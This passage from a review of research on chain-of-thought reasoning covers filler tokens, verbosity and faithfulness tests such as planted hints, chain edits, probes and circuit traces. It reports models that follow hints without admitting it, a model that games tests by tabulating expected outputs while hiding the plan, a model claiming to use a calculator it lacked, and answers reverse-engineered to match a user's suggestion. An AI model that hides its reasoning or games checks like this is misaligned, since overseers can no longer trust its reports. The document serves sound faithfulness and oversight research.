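
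This explains why a model can write good steps after seeing bad ones, but not why its answers improve after it writes them. The same experiments suggest that the model's own steps matter, because accuracy fell sharply when irrelevant demonstrations led InstructGPT to write irrelevant steps. Demonstrations can call up an existing skill, and the model can still use the steps it generates to reach the answer.

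For the same reason, a model's tolerance of errors in its demonstrations is weak evidence that it will tolerate errors in its own chain. The invalid solution about Leah contains no number that the model needs for the next problem, so the model can ignore the mistakes and copy the layout. But if the model writes 42 − 32 = 10 while solving Leah's problem, every later step that uses the 10 will be wrong unless the model corrects the error. Lin and colleagues saw one model's score fall sharply when they replaced its reasoning with incorrect reasoning. Lanham and colleagues made similar edits to the chains of language models in 2023.

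If demonstrations mainly call up a skill, they should help little when the model lacks it. One test is Blocksworld, a planning problem in which the model has to list the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern while tracking every block's position. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that major models, when given chain-of-thought examples of planning, tended to match the examples' style but often failed to reach a correct solution. The models also lost track of the blocks as they carried out a plan. The paper argues that such examples encourage a single line of reasoning, which works poorly on problems that require trying several paths and backing out of dead ends.

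Models may learn more from demonstrations on tasks where every step has the same form, such as joining the last letters of words, where chain-of-thought prompting gave LaMDA one of its largest gains. Wang and colleagues left these tasks out because the steps have no order or wording to disrupt. Their conclusion is based on arithmetic and factual questions, which were probably common in the models' training data.

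### Extra tokens without content

Even meaningless steps give a model more tokens to process before it answers. Wei and colleagues tested whether these extra tokens alone could explain the gains from chain-of-thought prompting. They had models write a row of dots, as long as the equation that would solve the problem, and then the answer. The models did about as well as they did with no steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites two 2023 studies that found the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

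Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers can't use such filler tokens or just hadn't learned to. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because the first digits add up to 10 and so do the second digits.

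On lists of twelve three-digit strings, the version of the model with dots before the answer scored 100%. The version without dots scored 66%, close to guessing, even though it had trained for five times as many rounds. The dots can help because the work divides into independent parts. The model can use each dot to add up one pair of strings, and its next layer can check whether a third string completes the sum.

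The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples contained dots and the other half listed the sums of all the pairs, which gave it a calculation it could spread across the dots. When every example contained only dots, accuracy on slightly longer lists stayed at about 71%, no better than without them. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use the dots either. Filler cannot replace such chains in general, because a dot feeds no intermediate result back into the network, and in theory even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰.

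Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that larger ones might. Some now do, without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models on questions such as "If a = 51 and b = 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79?" The models had to answer immediately after either the question or a fixed run of filler, and the demonstrations in the prompt contained the same filler. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions rose from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. On questions that required recalling two facts and adding them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points.

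Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help at all, which suggests that the models use filler to process the question that comes before it. To test this, Brauer and colleagues copied the model's internal values at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate result. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% it became the answer to the problem that the values came from. The dots therefore carried information specific to the question, although most of the changes just produced a wrong answer.

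The benefit is far from universal. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models ten demonstrations and compared their immediate answers with answers that came after the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows six of the models. The arithmetic problems have five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems have two four-digit numbers.

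| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |

The study's largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues could not insert the filler into that model's reply themselves, and they warn that selection effects may distort the model's figures.

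The type of filler also mattered, in ways that are hard to explain by extra computation alone. On multiplication, the fillers that most hurt Qwen3-235B's performance without demonstrations improved it most when the prompt included ten demonstrations. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy almost to zero because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote long outputs. In one experiment without demonstrations, filler still improved Qwen3-235B's performance when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from using any earlier text, including the question. The model can't have achieved that gain by working on the problem at the filler tokens.

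Given the newer findings, the 2022 result with dots is no longer good evidence that extra tokens are useless. But they don't show that extra tokens account for most of the benefit of a chain of thought, because filler helped less than ordinary written steps on the same problems.

### Longer chains with the same content

Filler experiments compare models with and without room to work, but a model that already writes its steps might also benefit from using more words. According to *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026), Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that lengthening the steps in demonstrations raised accuracy on eight benchmarks, and that even incorrect steps could work if they were long enough. Wang and Reid object that some of the added text, such as instructions to reread the question or verify the result, may have been useful in itself. Changing the demonstrations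 also changes what the model writes, so length was not the only difference.

Their own main experiment did not change the prompt. They sampled many solutions to the same question from each of 25 models, then paired a short solution with a longer one that followed the same plan and was at least 1.5 times the length. For the question about Leah's chocolates, the short solution might be "32 + 42 = 74, 74 − 35 = 39", and the long one might explain each sum in full sentences. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

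On MATH-500, the longer solutions of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones, which is practically no difference. For a family of models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, the longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate. On GSM8K, the advantage of longer solutions was greater for some models without built-in reasoning, including 7.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

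In the unpaired samples, longer solutions were more often wrong, because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly. For one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but pairing solutions by plan nearly eliminated it. The same tendency may explain at least part of the apparent harm from long reasoning in other studies.

Wang and Reid then had a language model label what the longer solution in each pair added, without telling it which solution was right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer solution was right than when it was wrong. Checking, such as putting the result back into the original equation, was more common when the longer solution was right. This correlation doesn't prove that the checks caused the better answers, but it fits the earlier arithmetic of how errors add up.

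In a second experiment, Wang and Reid gave four models rewritten chains that contained the same calculations in fewer or more words, with the numbers hidden so that the models could not copy the answer. The wordier versions usually raised scores by 1 to 4 points, and the size of the gain depended on which model had rewritten the chains. When Wang and Reid hid every number, the advantage of the wordier chains roughly tripled on the arithmetic benchmarks. Filler of the same length produced none of that advantage, so the models must have been using the content of the extra sentences.

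Both experiments hold the plan or the calculations fixed. This rules out giving up on an approach and trying another, which is one of the main things a reasoning model can do with a longer chain.

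## Testing from outside whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Accuracy scores measure how much written steps help on average, but they don't show whether the steps written for a particular question produced its answer. Researchers can test this from outside the network by changing the prompt or the written steps.

### Faithfulness as a causal claim

A chain of thought is faithful if the model gave its answer because of the reasoning it wrote. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) turn this into three conditions on the prompt P, the chain C and the answer A. Whatever in the prompt matters to the answer should affect it through the chain (P → C → A), not through a shortcut from P to A.

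A chain C is sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer A. This means that the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer after reading only the chain, is low. On a true-or-false question, the entropy is 1 bit if both answers still seem equally likely to the reader, and about 0.08 bits if the reader can be 99% sure of one.

A chain is complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the chain is known:

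I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0

Suppose the Nell problem comes with a note saying that a professor thinks the statement is false. If the model writes the usual three-hop proof that Nell is dorsy and then answers "false", the note has affected the answer without appearing in the chain, so the chain is an incomplete account of what produced the answer.

A chain of thought is necessary if changing it would change the answer, and only an experiment can establish whether it would. If a model had already determined its answer before writing a proof, the proof could be sufficient to support the answer without being necessary to produce it.

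A chain can meet one condition and fail another, so Jia and colleagues require all three. A chain that meets all three may still not show a reader why the model answered as it did. Suppose the professor's note leads the model to write "No quandle is dorsy" in its proof and conclude "false". The note affects the answer only through the chain, and the chain meets the three conditions, but a reader can't tell from the chain that the note mattered.

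To measure these properties, Jia and colleagues check how well a second model can predict the answer from the chain, and how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the chain. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs did so in 54.3%. Both measures ranked the models in the same order as these rates. Another measure, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the chain, ranked them in the reverse order. This is weak support for the two measures, because a measure would order two models correctly half the time by chance.

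### Planted hints

The most common outside test adds a hint to the prompt. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to an option other than the model's first answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. The experimenter then checks whether the chain mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to the prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the options in the demonstrations so that the right answers formed a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, but the explanations didn't mention the cues.

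In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

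In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the hinted answer least often, in 20.2% of runs, and Qwen3.5-27B most often, in 44.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint.

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged (%) |
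|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags attached to the question give this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4 |

A sixth hint, which only moved the target option to first place, changed few answers. Across the five hints in the table, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted this rate.

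These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young also used a method that first searched for keywords such as "professor" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% instead of 53.9%, which moved that hint from second-lowest to highest. A model can mention the professor and still present the answer as its own conclusion, and the keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement.

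DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study but 39% in the 2025 study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than treating any of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final replies. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short reply may omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the reply usually won't learn that the hint was mentioned in the reasoning.

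Models may also be more likely to mention some kinds of hints than others. Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### What silence about a hint shows

A chain that doesn't mention the hint may still have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests fail to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones, since any short text must leave out some of what influenced a large network.

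In one study of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind a hinted answer did not mention the hint, consistent with earlier results. The researchers then replaced each of these chains with three dots. If the answer changed, the original chain had been contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and hint. Another test was to train a model to unlearn one step at a time and check whether the answer it gave without reasoning changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that this method could test contained a step that affected the answer.

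Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain. Let p(prompt, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer, x the original prompt, xₕ the prompt with the hint, and c and cₕ the chains the model writes for them. Then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with the original prompt and chain, 0.3 when only the prompt changes, and 0.6 when only the chain changes. The direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.5, so the hint affects the answer mostly through the chain. With the hint about a professor, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The size of the indirect effect relative to the direct effect varied by model and hint.

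Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 chains. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its chains has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16. A person overseeing a model normally reads one chain, and at that rate most chains would not mention the hint.

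For two other hints, extra samples hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the difference between hints as evidence that their measure doesn't just reward repeated attempts. But a model that mentioned a hint once in a thousand attempts would produce the same result.

The objection still stands in a limited form. If a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, its explanation left out something that mattered, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the reasoning it did write. The example of the false premise about quandles shows why both can be true. A hint can bias the reasoning toward a particular answer, and that reasoning can then produce the answer.

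### The same question asked two ways

Hints are artificial, so a model's written reasoning might be more faithful without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning under ordinary conditions. One of their methods was to reverse a comparison. For example, an experimenter could ask whether the Nile is longer than the Danube, and separately whether the Danube is shorter than the Nile. The two questions mean the same thing, so they should get the same answer.

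If a model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, each with a plausible argument, something other than the facts has affected at least one answer. The model might, for instance, tend to answer "yes" to a certain form of question and select facts that support that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in such natural settings.

A single contradiction is weak evidence because models sample their outputs at random and may recall a different figure each time, so each chain could still be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Contradictions are stronger evidence if they recur over many samples and always go in the same direction. Even then, the experimenter can't identify the cause from the contradictions alone, whereas with a planted hint the experimenter knows what changed.

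### Edits to the chain

Hint tests change the prompt. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the chain instead, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model's chain multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and arrives at 7.2%. They made four kinds of edit:

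- **Truncation.** They cut the chain after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately.
- **Inserted mistakes.** Another model put an error into one sentence, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain from there. In the television problem, the 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, and it chose 4.67% from the available options.
- **Paraphrase.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the start of the chain, and the original model continued from the new wording.
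- **Filler.** They replaced the whole chain with dots.

*LIFT* (2025), a paper on training for faithfulness, defines a truncation score for each step. If q is the question, a the answer and r₁, …, rₙ the steps, the score of step i is

log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

If the answer has a probability of 0.98 after the full chain and 0.49 when the chain stops before step i, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score near zero means that the answer's probability was already close to its final value before step i, though the earlier steps may still have helped produce the answer.

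Lanham and colleagues summarised each task's results as a score that is zero if cutting or corrupting the chain never changes the answer, and higher the more often it does.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without and with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
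| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 → 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the last three tasks in the table. Heavy reliance on the chain didn't always improve accuracy much. On LogiQA, the model relied on its chain more than on any task except algebra, but its accuracy rose by only one point, so the steps probably spoiled almost as many answers as they corrected.

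Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the model was probably not encoding useful information in its choice of words. Filler did not improve accuracy, although it does for some newer models.

An answer that survives an inserted mistake doesn't prove that the model ignored its chain, because the model may have corrected the mistake. If an experimenter changes "Nell is a tovel" to "Nell is a skeff", the model may notice that no premise supports this, return to "Nell is a brimp" and finish the proof correctly. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, raise a similar problem with tests that remove or replace text, since the remaining text can restore the lost information. Reading what the model writes after the mistake helps to show whether it corrected the chain or ignored it, but a model can also correct an error without writing the correction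 down.

A changed answer can also mislead, because an inserted sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings may confuse the model. *LIFT* treats truncation as a useful independent check because it adds no unnatural text.

Edit tests can also compare ways of prompting. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting a model's reasoning changed its answer much more often when the model had first split the question into sub-questions than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought. By this measure, models relied more on the decomposed reasoning.

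### The line that states the answer

Many worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that this line distorts many edit tests. Garcia took complete solutions to GSM8K word problems, corrupted one third of each, then gave them to models and asked for the answer. The corruption swapped plus and minus signs or raised numbers by one, so corrupting the last third could change the stated answer.

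Corrupting the first or middle third of the chain of thought left Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy at 97% or 98%, while corrupting the last third lowered it to 21%. Most of that drop seems to come from the answer line rather than the last reasoning steps. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the same model's accuracy in each of the four conditions.

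| Reasoning | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 40 |
| Corrupted | 95 | 2 |

When the answer line was correct, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 5 points. Garcia concludes that the answer line dominates. But when the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% (right-hand column). The model did use the reasoning, though it often followed the explicit answer instead.

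The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5 7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution and in 2% when it came in a header before the question. Larger models followed the wrong answer less often. On the same set of problems, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5 32B in 1%.

These results don't show that the models had chosen their answers before they started to reason. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5 3B partway through writing its own solution and made it answer, the model was right 2% of the time after one step and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full solution. It seems to have worked towards its answer while writing, but when it read a finished solution, it tended to copy the stated result. It did this about as often with solutions it had written itself as with other solutions.

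The confound affects some tests more than others. When Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, the model regenerated the rest of the chain, so the original answer line was gone. Truncation tests are affected more, because cutting the last sentence often removes the stated answer along with any reasoning in it. The indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured may also be inflated. If a chain written under a hint ends by naming the hinted answer, pasting it under the original prompt will make that answer more likely, even if the reasoning contributes nothing.

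Garcia proposes that experimenters check that the model can't already answer without the chain, record where the chain states the answer, and corrupt every part of the chain rather than only one. Rerunning the test without the line that states the answer then shows how much of the effect came from it.

### Tasks that the model cannot do without the chain

Models rely most on a chain of thought when they can't get the answer without it. On seven of eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. They also tested addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, which let them control the difficulty. The answers with and without written steps matched more often when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

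This agrees with the theory of serial computation, in which written steps are optional unless a problem needs more serial work than the network's layers can do. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues studied this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Du and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

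As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out steps. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, gave four recent models 100 GSM8K problems with and without reasoning. The two answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

These figures are rough. Claude's rate rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one. Taking more samples shouldn't change the average for a single chain, so the measurement was probably unstable. Mehta also warns that asking for only the final answer may itself affect the result.

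### The steps that seem important and the steps that matter

Someone who reads a long chain has to decide which parts to take seriously. Du and colleagues tested whether the text of a step shows how much it mattered. They stopped a model before and after each step, let it finish 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V(s) is that proportion before the step and Q(s, a) the proportion after it, the importance of step a is

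A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later, in much the same words, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Steps with an effect of more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up about 2% of all steps in responses from Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off. Responses to very hard competition problems almost always had at least one such step, while responses to easier problems often had none. This is further evidence that chains matter more when the task is difficult.

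The readers in this study were language models. Without special training, they did better than chance at finding the important steps, but even the best scored only one ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements would allow. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task. Of the steps that the stronger trained models rated highest, 55% to 60% were important when the original response had reached a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were when it had reached a right one. This difference may be partly because the model that wrote the responses often made up a wrong answer in its final step, which was an easy clue.

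A step can score zero and still be necessary. In the Nell proof, a strong model would write "Nell is a tovel" in almost every attempt. The step then has an importance of zero because the model was already almost certain to reach the answer, but replacing it with something false could still ruin the proof. The measure finds steps that change how likely the model is to reach the answer, whereas edit tests are meant to find steps the answer depends on. A person might also judge importance differently from these models, but the study did not test this.

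Du and colleagues combined their measure with a planted hint, using a small reasoning model and 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. The share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, because the model was usually certain to give the suggested answer from the start.

An admission in a model's written reasoning is useful evidence for people overseeing the model, but the absence of one is not reassuring. The reasoning is most informative on tasks the model could not do without it, though even on those tasks a step that seems decisive may have had no effect on the answer.

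### Training models to be more faithful

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers and gives a model no incentive to explain how it reached them. Jia and colleagues kept that reward but changed how the model learned from it. In their most consistent method, only the tokens in the chain contribute directly to the weight updates, which encourages the model to put useful information there.

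They first trained a small model on arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Their method and three variants all made such mentions much more frequent. Restricting the updates to the chain of thought also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong.

In another experiment, a model had to repair faulty programs and earned its reward by passing visible tests. It learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, it almost never revealed this plan in its reasoning. Three of the four new methods made it reveal the plan much more often, but it still cheated.

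The improvement also carried over to a situation the model had not seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in the test. The model followed these hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model did. When it followed a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning, at least implicitly, about 90% of the time, while the ordinary model mentioned hints less often as training went on.

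Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for chains of thought that help a second model predict what the first would do in a different situation. When the question contains a hint, the different situation is the same question without the hint. If the chain of thought misleads the second model, the first model rewrites it to state the hint's influence openly and is then trained on the new version.

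One test question asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user added that they thought it wasn't. The model answered that it was wrong when the user's opinion was left out, but when it was included, the model agreed with the user and argued that the offence was minor. After training, the model still gave the user's answer, but it first explained that the act was inconsiderate and wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

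On a set of logical entailment questions, this training raised the second model's detection rate for hint-driven answers from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, which matters because the second model could also detect every hint-driven answer if the trained model always said it had followed a hint. Simply instructing models to be faithful worked much less well.

The gains were mostly limited to the kind of influence the models had trained on. When the different situation was a related question instead of a removed hint, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and not at all on MMLU. Training on one kind of situation did not help with the other. Hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, remained difficult. On a score that combines detected cases and avoided false alarms, a large Qwen3 model improved from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but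 only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

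## Evidence from inside the model

Hint and edit tests show whether an answer changes, but not what the network computed to reach it. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also study its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. They have found a model making up a calculation and have predicted some answers long before the chain reached them. But these methods work only for some prompts so far, and researchers can easily mistake an answer they read from the activations for the model's final one.

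### Probes, interventions and circuit traces

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. In the Nell problem, a probe might predict "quandle" before the model writes that Nell is a quandle. If it does so reliably on new problems, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. If the probe fails, the activations may still contain the information in a form that the probe can't detect.

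An intervention changes the model's activations while it runs. If an experimenter replaces the activations that represent "quandle" with those for "skeff", and the model then writes that Nell is not dorsy, those activations must have helped produce the conclusion. Interventions can also mislead, because they may put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would cause.

A circuit trace maps a route from the prompt to the output. Researchers first identify features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then estimate how much each feature strengthens or weakens the others. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the computation, and they test it with interventions. A trace can suggest where the content of a written step came from, which neither a probe nor an edit to the text can do.

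### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in three cases.

In the first case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The trace showed it computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation. When the researchers suggested different answers in the prompt, the model still got 8 for the square root of 64 and reached the correct final answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

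The second case required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the trace, but they could not rule out a computation that their method had missed, such as a guess weighted towards 1 and −1, where the cosines of random angles tend to cluster.

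The third case used the same cosine, which the model then had to multiply by 5. This time the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and the trace showed that it got this by dividing 4 by 5. The true value is about 0.76, so a reader could not have detected this from the number alone. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain consistently ended at the new one.

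The user's suggestion may have affected the answer through the chain, as in the Nell example with the professor's note, so an edit test could easily miss its influence.

These three examples show that each kind of reasoning can occur, but not how often. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers had a clear idea of what they might find. Across all their work on the model, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. They traced a replacement model, which uses 30 million features to approximate part of the original network. Differences between the two models appear in the graph as errors that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

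### Reading the answer before the chain ends

Probes take little enough compute to use on hundreds of responses. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from part of the chain of thought. Probes that used activations from a single token did little better than chance. The successful ones combined activations from the whole chain so far, giving more weight to the most informative tokens.

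The researchers compared these probes with two other methods. One was truncation, which forced the model to answer partway through the chain. The other used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the text of the unfinished chain had indicated a final answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text indicated an answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's probability for the final answer was at least 90% throughout the reasoning. In one of these responses, to a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed.

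On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the two benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed over the chain. A value near zero means that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

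Model size also mattered. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. This agrees with the tests from outside the model, in which models relied most on written steps when a task was hard for them.

Sometimes the chain changed the answer. One MMLU-Redux question asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that is right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model began to discuss the differences between the two versions. It then corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

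Boppana and colleagues also counted the points where a model backtracked, reconsidered or wrote that it had realised something. They describe these as occurring almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux show a weaker contrast. Such points made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses and 2.0% in responses where the probe was confident throughout. The written reconsideration tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction in some settings and precede it in others, and the pattern depended on how many steps the researchers allowed between the two.

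### Why later steps may still matter

Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative when the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that the probe can already read with confidence. They showed that much of this text can be cut with little loss of accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

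That is an average over many questions, and some steps matter only occasionally. A check, for example, can help only when the first answer is wrong. In the Python example, the model would have given the wrong answer if it had stopped at 90% confidence.

A probe learns to predict how the chain will end, and any clue to the likely outcome improves its score, so it may also succeed before the model has settled on an answer. Du and colleagues found similar early signs of the outcome without using activations, by repeatedly restarting a model from different points in its chain. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards from 24% to 61%. But the model still wrote out the rest of its reasoning after each restart, so these results don't show that it could have succeeded without the later steps.

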